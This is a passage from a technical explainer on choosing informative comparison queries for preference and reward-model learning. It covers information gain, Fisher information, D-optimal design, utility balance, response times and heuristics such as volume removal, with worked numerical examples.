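The score is the gap between the entropy of an average and an average of entropies. When the probabilities $p_w$ vary only slightly around $p$, a second-order Taylor expansion of $h$ gives

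$$h(\mathbb{E}[p_w]) - \mathbb{E}[h(p_w)] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}h''(p)\,\mathrm{Var}(p_w) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_w)}{2p(1-p)},$$

because the second derivative of $h$ is $-1/(p(1-p))$. The slope of the logistic curve at $\mu$ is $p(1-p)$, so a spread of $\sigma$ in the log-odds becomes a spread of about $\sigma p(1-p)$ in the probability. The variance is the square of that, $\sigma^2p^2(1-p)^2$. Substituting it gives

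$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,p(1-p) \text{ nats}.$$

The factor $\sigma^2$ measures how much the system still has to learn about this pair, and $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the person's answer, which peaks at $p = 0.50$. For a given $\sigma$, the score is highest when the person is equally likely to choose either option. But $\sigma$ is rarely the same for all pairs and tends to be larger when the options differ more, so near-ties do not necessarily score highest.

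The formula also explains the first row of the earlier table. The spread of the log-odds is $\beta$ times the spread of the reward gap. When $\beta$ is small, $p$ is close to 0.50 for every pair, and the gain is approximately $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g_w)/8$. The gaps in the first and third columns both have a standard deviation of 3, so their scores nearly agree. Halving $\beta$ in this range cuts every score to a quarter, so the system needs about four times as many answers to learn the same amount.

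### Fisher information and D-optimality

The same approximation can be applied to all the weights at once, and this connects information gain to a much older branch of statistics. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes as the parameters change. Formally, it is the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood. For the linear Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, a set of queries with feature differences $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ has the Fisher information matrix

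$$\mathcal{I}(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}, \qquad p_i = S(w \cdot \Delta_i).$$

Each query adds to the Fisher information matrix the direction in feature space that it tests, weighted by the variance of its answer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this matrix to choose comparisons for training language models' reward models. They interpret it as favoring varied feature differences and uncertain answers.

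Suppose the current posterior is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The inverse of $\Sigma$ measures how precisely the system knows the weights, and new answers add their Fisher information to it. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the log-determinant of its covariance, plus a constant, so the drop in entropy is

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\big(\Sigma^{-1} + \mathcal{I}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\big(\Sigma^{-1}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\big(\mathbf{1} + \mathcal{I}\,\Sigma\big),$$

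where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, derive this expression for a broad class of models. For one query, the log-odds have variance $\sigma^2 = \Delta^{\top}\Sigma\Delta$ and the determinant reduces to a single number:

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(1 + \sigma^2p(1-p)\big).$$

When $\sigma^2p(1-p)$ is small, $\ln(1+x) \approx x$ and the score reduces to the earlier formula. Kirsch and Gal show that the earlier formula always gives a value at least as large as the logarithmic one. It also scores a batch by summing the scores of its individual queries, so it doesn't account for overlap between them.

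The term $\ln\det(\Sigma^{-1})$ is the same for every candidate, so the system can simply maximise $\det(\Sigma^{-1} + \mathcal{I})$. This is the Bayesian form of D-optimality, a classical rule for designing experiments that originally maximises $\det(\mathcal{I})$. In both forms, a larger determinant means that the region of plausible weights has a smaller volume. The Bayesian form is more practical for choosing one query at a time, because the Fisher information of a single query has a determinant of zero when there are two or more weights. Adding the prior, or the information from earlier answers, removes that problem.

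A robot might be learning one weight for speed and one for clearance, with posterior variances of 1 and 0.25 and no correlation. $\Sigma^{-1}$ then has diagonal entries 1 and 4 and a determinant of 4. The robot can ask about either speed or clearance, and each query has $p = 0.50$ and a feature difference of one unit. Asking about speed adds 0.25 to the first entry and raises the determinant to $1.25 \times 4 = 5$, a gain of 0.16 bits. Asking about clearance adds the same amount to the second entry but raises the determinant to $1 \times 4.25 = 4.25$, a gain of 0.04 bits, so the robot should ask about speed.

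This link is exact for ordinary measurements. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes software for designing experiments, shows that maximising expected information gain in linear regression with a normal prior and known noise is the same as choosing a D-optimal set of additional observations. The noise in such measurements doesn't depend on the weights, so the information matrix has no factor $p(1-p)$ and the experimenter can plan the whole design in advance. The noise in a choice does depend on the weights, so calculating the Fisher information requires $w$, which is the quantity the comparisons are meant to estimate.

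The usual remedy is to calculate each $p_i$ from the current best estimate of $w$. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) instead uses a matrix that needs no estimated parameters to guide the choice of questions. Another way to avoid the estimate is to drop $p_i(1-p_i)$ and maximise the determinant of $\sum_i \Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$. Shen and colleagues point out that this would be D-optimal if the answers were measurements with constant Gaussian noise. The rule still favours varied questions, but it doesn't give less weight to those whose answers are almost certain.

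When the noise is constant, minimising the volume of uncertainty about the weights has a practical benefit, because it also minimises the worst uncertainty about any prediction. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this result, a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, for a design that spreads its observations over the available feature vectors $x$ in proportions $\pi(x)$. Let $V = \sum_x \pi(x)xx^{\top}$. The variance of the prediction at $x$ is proportional to $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$. Under a D-optimal design, which minimises the volume, the largest value of $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$ equals the number of features. No design can make this maximum smaller, because the average of $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$ over a design's own observations always equals the number of features.

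### Where the approximation fails

Both formulas assume that the log-odds vary little enough for a local expansion to hold. The table compares them with the true gain for the Bradley–Terry model, calculated by numerical integration over a Gaussian posterior. All gains are in bits.

| Mean $\mu$ | Spread $\sigma$ | True gain | $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma^2p(1-p))$ | $\tfrac12\sigma^2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
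| 0 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Up to a spread of about 1, both formulas are accurate enough for most purposes. At a spread of 4 and even odds, both give more than 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two answers. Overestimates would do little harm if they affected all queries alike, but in the last row both formulas are too low, so they rank that query below the one with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 2$, even though it is more informative. The formulas calculate the variance of the answer from the best guess alone, which at $\mu = 4$ is that the person will almost certainly pick the first option. With a spread of 4, there is still a substantial chance that the person prefers the second.

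The same failure becomes extreme in the limit of error-free choice. As $\beta$ grows, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially for any pair with a non-zero estimated gap, so the query's Fisher information falls to zero, even though its true score can approach a full bit, as shown above. The formulas fail because the spread of the log-odds grows in proportion to $\beta$.

The formulas can give misleading scores when the posterior has several separate modes (peaks of probability), even if each peak is narrow. Suppose a system has two equally likely hypotheses, with log-odds close to +3 and −3, and the spread around each is 0.1. One answer is worth about 0.72 bits, because it will probably reveal which hypothesis is right. But if the system fits its Gaussian to the first peak alone, it gets $p = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ and scores the query at 0.0003 bits, so it will pass over the question that could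 correct its mistake. Fitting one wide Gaussian to both peaks gives $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 3$, and the simpler formula then returns 1.62 bits.

Kirsch and Gal warn of both problems. A posterior usually becomes narrow and roughly Gaussian once there is enough data, but active learning matters most when data are scarce, and the posterior of a large neural network can have many modes. The curvature in these formulas also does not depend on which answer the person gives, so they treat an expected answer and a surprising one as equally informative. For query C in the earlier comparison of four queries, the surprising answer was about nine times as informative as the expected one. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how well such local approximations work for reward models built on deep networks. Shen and colleagues apply the linear formula to only the network's last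 layer, which treats the features computed by the earlier layers as known.

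## Does the criterion prefer near-ties or clear-cut comparisons?

For a given spread, the small-uncertainty formula scores a question highest when the system gives both answers equal probability. This does not by itself mean that people should be shown pairs they can hardly choose between, because the system can arrive at equal probabilities for quite different reasons, and the value of the answer depends on the reason.

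### Three ways to reach 50–50

A predicted tie is a pair for which the system gives each answer a 50% probability. The earlier comparison of four queries included two such pairs. The options in query A are equally good under every plausible $w$, so the answer gives no information about $w$. The options in query B are very different, and the system cannot predict which one this user prefers, so the answer gives 0.71 bits.

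Two options can also be nearly tied in reward under the user's true weights $w$, even though other plausible weights separate them widely. The system can't identify such a near-tie in advance because it depends on $w$, which is unknown, so it scores the pair by averaging over all the weights that are still plausible.

### A question about speed

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot whose user might prefer any speed from 0 to 10 m/s, with all speeds equally likely. Asking the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1 m/s divides the range exactly in half, but the user can barely tell the two apart. To put a number on the problem, suppose that a user with preferred speed $\theta$ gives speed $v$ a reward of $-(v-\theta)^2$. The reward gap between speeds $a$ and $b$ is then

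$$R(a)-R(b) = (b-\theta)^2-(a-\theta)^2 = 2(b-a)(m-\theta), \qquad m = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

The midpoint $m$ determines which of the two speeds each user prefers, and the distance $b-a$ determines how reliably they choose it. When $m = 5$, the answer entropy is exactly 1 bit for any pair.

With $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of picking 4.9 over 5.1 are $0.4(5-\theta)$. Even a user who wants the robot to stand still picks 4.9 only 88 per cent of the time, and half of all plausible users pick their preferred option less than 73 per cent of the time. The expected choice noise is 0.81 bits, which leaves an information gain of 0.19 bits.

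For 4 against 6, the log-odds are $4(5-\theta)$. Now only users within 0.25 m/s of the midpoint, one in twenty, are that unreliable. The expected choice noise falls to 0.12 bits and the gain rises to 0.88 bits, more than four times the earlier gain.

Moving the speeds still further apart increases the gain a little more. For pairs centred on 5 that are at least 2 m/s apart, the gain is approximately $1 - 0.24/(b-a)$ bits, so 0 against 10 scores highest, at 0.98. That result isn't literally true of the task, since a robot moving at 0 m/s never fetches the plate. The formula gives its highest scores at the extremes, where the quadratic reward is least believable.

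Now suppose the user's preferred speed is exactly 5 m/s. Speeds of 4 and 6 m/s tie, so the user is equally likely to choose either. The system's entropy still falls by 0.88 bits, because either answer rules out most of one half of the range. The probability density at 5 m/s does not change.

Repeating the question could reveal the tie. If the user picked 4 m/s the first time and 6 m/s the second, the posterior would be a narrow peak around 5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 2.9 at the outset. But after the first answer, the system gives such a reversal a 5 per cent probability, so the repeat scores 0.17 bits. Comparing 1.5 with 3.5 m/s scores 0.76 bits, so the system asks that question instead.

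### Predicted odds against spread

The closed formula of Houlsby and colleagues extends the comparison to any pair whose reward gap has a Gaussian posterior. The table gives the expected information gain in bits. The mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the reward gap are in probit units.

| Mean of the gap | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 0$ | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
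| $\mu = 1$ | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| $\mu = 2$ | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The predicted tie scores highest in each column, but a one-sided pair with a wide spread can score higher than a tie with a narrow one. The pair with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 2$ scores 0.38 bits, even though the predicted probability that the user picks the first option is 81 per cent. A predicted tie with $\sigma = 0.5$ scores only 0.10 bits. A pair with $\mu = 2$ needs a $\sigma$ of about 1.6 to match a predicted tie with $\sigma = 1$.

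The advantage of the predicted tie also shrinks as the spread grows. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the tie scores about four times as much as the pair with $\mu = 2$, but at $\sigma = 2$ it scores only 1.4 times as much. When uncertainty is high, finding a pair with a wide spread therefore matters more than finding one with even odds.

With a linear reward, doubling every feature difference between two options doubles both the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of the log-odds, so the available pairs do not include every combination of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

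### The best contrast along one feature

This trade-off has an exact solution when two options differ in only one feature and the system already has a fair idea of its weight. Let the weight have posterior mean $\bar w > 0$ and a small standard deviation $s$, let the options differ by $x$, and set $\beta = 1$. The log-odds have mean $\bar w x$ and spread $sx$, so the small-uncertainty formula gives

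$$I \approx \tfrac12 s^2x^2p(1-p) \text{ nats}, \qquad p = S(\bar w x).$$

Since $s$ is fixed, the best contrast is the one that maximises $x^2p(1-p)$. Write $z = \bar w x$ for the log-odds. The logarithm of $z^2p(1-p)$ has derivative $2/z + 1 - 2p$, and $2p - 1 = \tanh(z/2)$, so the maximum satisfies

$$z\tanh(z/2) = 2.$$

The solution is $z \approx 2.4$, or $p \approx 0.92$, so the most informative pair is one where the person makes the expected choice about 92 per cent of the time. The peak is fairly flat, and any pair with $p$ between 0.82 and 0.97 provides at least three quarters of the maximum. A pair with $p = 0.62$ provides only 13 per cent of it.

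*Logistic regression in three-point designs* (Vågerö and Sundberg, 2004) gives the same result for drug trials, where researchers want to know how steeply the chance of a response rises with the dose. To estimate the steepness as precisely as possible, the low and high doses should produce responses in 8.3 and 91.7 per cent of patients. D-optimality, which also considers how precisely the trial locates the centre of the curve, places the doses closer together, at 13.6 and 86.4 per cent. In a preference model the centre is already known, because two options with equal rewards always have even odds of being preferred.

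The best contrast can be narrower than the widest available because people report only which option they prefer. If they could report the size of the reward gap with constant noise, the widest contrast would always be best. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) notes this difference between linear and logistic regression. The D-optimal design for a straight-line fit puts half its observations at each end of the available range, while the D-optimal design for logistic regression puts them inside the range if the range is wide enough.

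The system learns the size of the speed weight from such a pair. It has already inferred the sign, which is that this person likes speed, and how often the person fails to pick the faster run shows how strongly. If speed were the only feature, the size would only measure the person's reliability and would not affect which run is best. With several features, the size matters a great deal because the robot needs an estimate of how much clearance the person would give up for more speed.

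If the sign of the weight is still in doubt, the best contrast is larger. Suppose the standard deviation of the weight is half its mean, so there is a 2 per cent chance that the person dislikes speed. The 92 per cent pair, which has log-odds of 2.4, is then worth 0.09 bits, but a very large contrast is worth up to 0.16 bits, because even a careless person would reveal a reversed preference. If the standard deviation is only a fifth of the mean, a reversal is so unlikely that a very large contrast is worth almost nothing, while the 92 per cent pair is worth 0.013 bits.

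Aiming for 92 per cent also requires a good estimate of the weight, as the review *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* points out for optimal logistic designs in general. If the true weight is half the guess, a pair chosen for log-odds of 2.4 has log-odds of 1.2 and provides 58 per cent of the information that the best pair would. If the true weight is twice the guess, the chosen pair provides only 42 per cent, so it is safer for the contrast to be somewhat too small than too large.

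This matters more when the guess is less certain. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) compared designs based on a single guess with designs that average over a prior. In logistic regression, the two differed little when the prior was concentrated, but greater uncertainty about the slope noticeably changed the best design and made the single-guess design less efficient.

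Wide contrasts carry another risk for systems that use maximum likelihood instead of a posterior. If a person has a 92 per cent chance of giving the expected answer on each of ten pairs, there is a 42 per cent chance that all ten answers go the expected way, and the best-fitting weight is then infinite. Vågerö and Sundberg found the same problem in trials with response rates of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The estimated steepness was infinite in 12 per cent of cases with ten patients per dose, and in 1.5 per cent with twenty. A prior keeps the estimate finite, though Vågerö and Sundberg warn that it can hide how little information the data contain.

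### Large differences that cancel

A pair that differs in several features can have both a wide spread and even odds. For example, one run can be much faster while the other stays much further from the china, so that the advantages roughly balance. Suppose speed and clearance each have an estimated weight of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and uncorrelated errors. The table compares three pairs under the Bradley–Terry model.

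| Difference in speed | Difference in clearance | Chance of picking the first run, at the estimated weights | Spread of the log-odds | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.4 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.013 bits |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.0006 bits |
| +2.4 | −2.4 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.07 bits |

The last two pairs are both predicted ties, but the one with large cancelling differences scores more than a hundred times as high as the other, and five times as high as the best single-feature contrast. The answer to this comparison shows which of the two weights is larger, which the robot needs to know to make trade-offs. It gives no information about their overall size, because the pair would still tie if both weights doubled.

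Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate reward differences. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about either player's ability. Both useful pairs in the table fit this advice if "moderate" refers to the total reward gap, though the individual features can differ a great deal.

But pairs with large cancelling differences can still be hard to answer. In the example, the system has already learned each weight to within about 20 per cent, and a typical user would pick the better run only 63 per cent of the time. Early in learning, when the weights could still be almost anything, the same pair would split users into those who clearly prefer one run and those who clearly prefer the other. This fits Bıyık and colleagues' report that their method asks particularly easy questions at the start. Later, the informative questions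 tend to be hard for people unless the pool contains pairs with still larger differences.

### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that near-ties deserve priority when training reward models for language models. Their goal is to correctly predict which response people prefer in every pair in a dataset. This depends on the sign of each reward gap, which is hardest to determine for near-ties.

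Their argument depends on where a confidence interval lies as well as how wide it is. An interval from 1 to 5 for a pair's log-odds is wide but already settles the sign, whereas a much narrower interval from −0.5 to 0.7 does not. Their simpler algorithm selects the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, defined as the half-width of the interval minus the absolute value of the estimated log-odds.

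Zhao and Jun illustrate the reduction in answers needed with $d$ pairs that each test a separate weight. One pair has small log-odds $\epsilon$, and the rest have log-odds of 1. A rule based on width alone spreads its questions evenly, so every pair gets as many questions as the hardest one needs, and the total grows in proportion to $d/\epsilon^2$. Zhao and Jun's rule settles the easy pairs quickly and uses its remaining questions on the near-tie, for a total proportional to $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

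Expected information gain behaves like the width rule here. After $n$ answers about one of these pairs, the variance of its log-odds is roughly $1/(np(1-p))$, so the next answer is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{np(1-p)}\cdot p(1-p) = \frac{1}{2n} \text{ nats}.$$

The odds cancel out, so in the long run the system asks about each pair equally often, whether it is a near-tie or a clear-cut comparison. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how strong each preference is, but it wastes most of the answers for someone who only needs to know which response is preferred. However, predicting a near-tie wrongly loses little reward, because the two responses are almost equally good.

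### Utility balance in market research

Market researchers have argued about near-ties since well before language models. In conjoint analysis, they ask people to choose between product descriptions, or to rate them, and estimate how much each feature contributes to a product's utility, their term for reward. Designers of choice questions traditionally assumed that every feature has a weight of zero, which makes every pair a tie. They therefore ignored how likely people were to choose each option and concentrated on varying the features.

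Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, proposed using prior estimates of the weights to make the options in each question more equal in utility. When they applied the method to five designs, it cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50 per cent. The reduction was smaller, but still substantial, when the prior estimates were badly wrong.

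Products could differ greatly and still satisfy utility balance. Huber and Zwerina weighed balance against three other principles, including minimal overlap, which requires the options in a question to share as few feature values as possible. Combining balance with minimal overlap produces options with large differences that cancel out in overall utility. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, found that D-optimal designs can vary most features much as a standard design would and use one feature to adjust the choice probabilities. Price is a natural choice for that feature because a better product can always be made more expensive.

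The main criticism comes from *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005), which examines Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a widely used program that shows each respondent pairs "as nearly equal as possible in estimated utility" and asks for a rating of how much better one is. The use of ratings matters because, if their noise is constant, the information matrix is $\sum_i\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$, and even odds add no information. If every pair is perfectly balanced, every $\Delta_i$ is perpendicular to $w$, so the determinant is zero and the data don't reveal the overall size of the weights. In simulations, the program's questions were 26.5 per cent less efficient than a fixed design.

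Hauser and Toubia also found that choosing the pair that looks most balanced biases the estimates. A pair often looks balanced because of errors in earlier answers, so the true gap tends to be larger than the estimated one. In a simulation of 1,000 respondents, a feature with a true value of 10 received an average estimate of 11.8, and one with a true value of 100 received 111.6. These estimates were 18 and 12 per cent too high, a difference large enough to distort the estimated trade-off between the two features.

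These objections apply much less to questions that ask only for a choice. Hauser and Toubia agree that balance can make choice questions more efficient, and they found no such bias in an adaptive method that used choice questions. They also prove, for two options and a related measure of efficiency, that the best questions become more balanced as people answer more accurately. The reward gap of the best single-feature contrast also shrinks as people answer more accurately. Its log-odds stay at 2.4, so the best gap is 2.4 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.24 when $\beta = 10$.

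Perfect balance would be a mistake even for choices, because predicted ties do not reveal the overall size of the weights. In the improved design that Hauser and Toubia cite from Huber and Zwerina, 11 of the 15 pairs were balanced, compared with none in the original. The other four pairs could still provide information about the size of the weights.

It is less clear whether people answer balanced questions more carefully. Hauser and Toubia cite researchers who suggest that respondents take longer over balanced choices and therefore make fewer errors. In their own data on laptop bags, the estimated response error was 16 per cent larger for the program's balanced pairs than for a fixed set of questions. But those respondents gave ratings, so the result may not hold for choices.

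### Response times

The time a person takes to choose can also show how strong their preference is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. These choices are so one-sided that they hardly show whether a customer dislikes a product mildly or strongly, but customers tend to skip a product faster when they strongly dislike it.

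The paper uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers, at $+a$ and $-a$. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap $g$. The choice probability and the mean decision time are

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ag}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{g}\tanh(ag).$$

The choices follow the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 2a$, so a person who demands more evidence chooses more reliably but takes longer. The mean decision time is longest at a tie, where it equals $a^2$.

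The table shows the effect for $a = 1$. The last column gives each answer's weight when the system estimates the reward parameters from choices alone. This weight is $a^2$ times the variance of a choice scored as +1 or −1.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better option | Mean decision time | Weight of the choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
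| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 6 | over 0.9999 | 0.17 | 0.00002 |

As the gap grows from 3 to 6, the choices barely change, but the decision time halves. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives exactly $g/a$, so the system can estimate the weights by ordinary linear regression. Each answer's guaranteed weight is then the shortest mean decision time among the questions asked. If the largest gap in the set is 3, this weight is 0.33, about 30 times the weight of the choice alone at that gap. For weak preferences, the paper found that response times added little but did no harm.

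Expected information gain as defined so far counts only the choice, so it underrates clear-cut comparisons for a system that also records response times. Including the time in the answer $y$ would raise their scores. Response times also matter to a system that doesn't learn from them if its budget is in minutes rather than questions. In the drift-diffusion model, the single-feature contrast that yields the most information per second of decision time has log-odds $z$ satisfying $z = 3\tanh z$. This raises the best log-odds from 2.4 to about 3.0, where the person makes the expected choice 95 per cent of the time. Reading or watching the options takes the same time for every pair of equal length, and including that time moves the optimum back towards 2.4.

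Decision times must be measured cleanly to be used. The 2024 paper assumes that the time a person needs to take in the options is constant and known, although its simulations suggest that not knowing it makes little difference. This assumption is harder to defend for language models, because people must read two long responses. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) addresses part of the problem with a training objective designed so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same drift-diffusion model to a system that must adapt to a new kind of user from a few examples. It proves that the system cannot adapt to every new user from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

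## Why not simply ask where the system is most uncertain?

Most active learning systems use a simpler rule than expected information gain and ask the question whose answer they are least able to predict. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022), in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, describe this rule, uncertainty sampling, as probably the simplest and most common, and *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) still ranks it as the most frequent choice. Several other shortcuts are in use. Each leaves out part of the expected information gain, and the missing part determines when the shortcut works.

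### Answer entropy

The usual measure of uncertainty is answer entropy, which for two options is $h(\bar p)$, the entropy of the pooled prediction. Expected information gain subtracts the expected choice noise from this entropy. Choosing the pair with the highest answer entropy, without subtracting the noise, is known as maximum entropy sampling. As Houlsby and colleagues explain, this rule comes from regression problems where every measurement is equally noisy. Subtracting the noise there would not change the ranking. In preference learning the noise differs from pair to pair, because people choose less consistently between options they like about equally.

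Ignoring choice noise matters more as the system learns. If a person likes two options equally, the answer entropy of that pair stays at 1 bit however many times the system asks. But the information gain keeps falling, and after 100 answers about the pair, the next one provides only about 0.007 bits. Once the system knows the weights well, nearly all the remaining answer entropy is choice noise, so maximum entropy sampling selects the questions that the person answers least consistently.

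Two common variants are least confidence, which selects the question whose most probable answer has the lowest probability, and margin sampling, which selects the one with the smallest difference between its two most probable answers. With two options, both give the same ranking as entropy, since all three scores rise as the probabilities approach 50–50. With three options, the rankings can differ. For example, margin sampling ranks predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 above 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while the other two rules reverse the order.

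Many systems train only one reward model, so they have a single prediction $\hat p$ for each pair and use $h(\hat p)$ as the score. With one set of weights, answer entropy equals choice noise, so the formula for information gain gives zero for every question. The score $h(\hat p)$ therefore cannot distinguish uncertainty about the person's preferences from the person's indifference between the options. Like the small-uncertainty formula, $\tfrac12\sigma^2p(1-p)$, it favors even odds, but it omits $\sigma^2$. It ranks the candidates nearly correctly only if $\sigma$ is similar for all of them.

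Shen and colleagues show the effect in a small example, where a neural network learns a reward with two peaks on a plane. In each round they drew 1,000 random points and used each rule to select 200 comparisons. Entropy sampling mostly paired points with similar rewards, much as random selection did, so its comparisons traced the contours of the reward function. D-optimality also accounts for how far apart the points are in the network's features, and it produced a more varied set.

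### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, introduced a rule called volume removal and tested it on driving preferences. It starts from Bayes' rule without the final rescaling. Before the answer, the probabilities of all the possible weights add up to 1. Multiplying each by $P(y \mid Q,w)$ reduces the total to the pooled prediction $\bar p(y)$, so the answer $y$ "removes" a volume of $1-\bar p(y)$. Averaging over the possible answers gives the score

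$$V(Q) = \sum_y \bar p(y)\,\big(1-\bar p(y)\big) = 1-\sum_y \bar p(y)^2.$$

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) restates the original version of volume removal, which maximises the smaller of the two possible removed volumes instead of their average. For two options, the average is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$ and the smaller volume is $\min(\bar p, 1-\bar p)$. Both increase as $\bar p$ approaches 0.50, so both versions rank pairs exactly as answer entropy does.

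This rule would be sound if people never made mistakes. The likelihood would be 1 for weights that fit the answer and 0 for the rest, so multiplying by it would remove the weights that don't fit and leave the others unchanged. With a uniform prior, the logarithm of the remaining volume would equal the entropy of the posterior. A noisy answer instead scales down every weight's probability by some factor without eliminating any weights. If the factor is the same for all of them, rescaling restores the original distribution.

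This is what happens when all the options are identical. For a query with $K$ options, the pooled probabilities add up to 1, so

$$0 \le \sum_y\left(\bar p(y)-\frac1K\right)^2 = \sum_y \bar p(y)^2-\frac1K, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V(Q)\le 1-\frac1K.$$

The score reaches this maximum whenever every answer has a pooled probability of $1/K$. Under the Boltzmann model, a person shown $K$ copies of one trajectory picks each copy with probability $1/K$, whatever the person's weights, so this query gets the highest possible score. But its answer entropy and expected choice noise are both $\log_2 K$, so its information gain is zero, the lowest possible.

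Bıyık and colleagues published this result in 2019. Their printed proof squares the choice probabilities before averaging over $w$, but the formula they maximise, which is also the one used here, squares the average. Identical options reach the maximum either way. Their further point, that volume removal cannot distinguish query A from query B in the earlier comparison, holds only when the average is squared. Both queries then score 0.50, even though both hypotheses predict a coin toss for A and confidently predict opposite answers for B.

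Volume removal also has a guarantee that is weaker than it sounds. A greedy system needs only about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove at least $1-\epsilon$ times as much volume. But each answer to a question about identical trajectories halves the volume, so ten such questions would remove 99.9 per cent of it without teaching the system anything. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* therefore concedes that the guarantee is not very informative about learning.

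Banning exact duplicates would not solve the problem, because the score approaches its maximum as two options become more alike. Suppose the robot that was unsure whether its user prefers 0 or 10 m/s could compare 5 m/s with either 5.01 or 7 m/s. The first pair has a volume score of 0.50 and the second has a score of 0.48, so volume removal selects the first, even though it is expected to provide only 0.0006 bits of information, compared with 0.85 bits for the second.

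Yet volume removal had worked in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimisation. The early systems searched a continuous space of trajectories with a quasi-Newton method, which climbs from a starting point and stops at a nearby peak. The volume score has many local peaks, some of which are informative questions, and a more thorough search could have found the useless questions instead.

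The details of the choice model may also have helped. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic likelihood with $\min(1, e^{g_w})$ for the first option and $\min(1, e^{-g_w})$ for the second. If a system also used this approximation in the volume score, identical options would remove no volume, because both expressions equal 1 when the gap $g_w$ is zero. The failure proof would not cover such a system, because it applies to choice probabilities that sum to 1.

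Even at the local peaks, users sometimes got hard questions. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for preference-based learning, notes that volume removal often shows people very similar trajectories. According to *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), this happens because the robot is very uncertain which of them is better, but the person is also very uncertain. One remedy in the library first chooses sets of reward parameters, then has a planner compute the best trajectory for each.

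Another remedy is to let people answer "About Equal". *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* shows that a pair of identical trajectories is then no longer the best query. With the paper's settings, a person shown such a pair would answer "About Equal" with probability 0.46 and pick each trajectory with probability 0.27. The pair's volume score is 0.64, just below the three-answer maximum of 0.67. A question that half of users would confidently answer one way and half the other scores only 0.50, because hardly anyone would choose "About Equal". Volume removal therefore still ranks the useless identical pair above the clear question. In simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, with or without the extra option.

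### Committee votes and ensemble variance

Query by committee measures disagreement among sampled models, which a single model can't show. If a share $v$ of the models votes for the first option, the question's score is the vote entropy, $h(v)$. With enough posterior samples, $v$ approaches $P(g_w>0)$, so vote entropy approaches the information gain of a question put to someone who never errs. It doesn't account for answers that contradict the person's own preference.

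Counting votes can make a question look far more informative than it is. If half the models predict 0.51 and half predict 0.49, the vote is evenly split and the score is 1 bit, but a real answer provides only 0.0003 bits of information. Votes can also hide useful disagreement, as they did for query C. Comparing the models' probabilities instead of their votes, as BALD does, avoids both problems.

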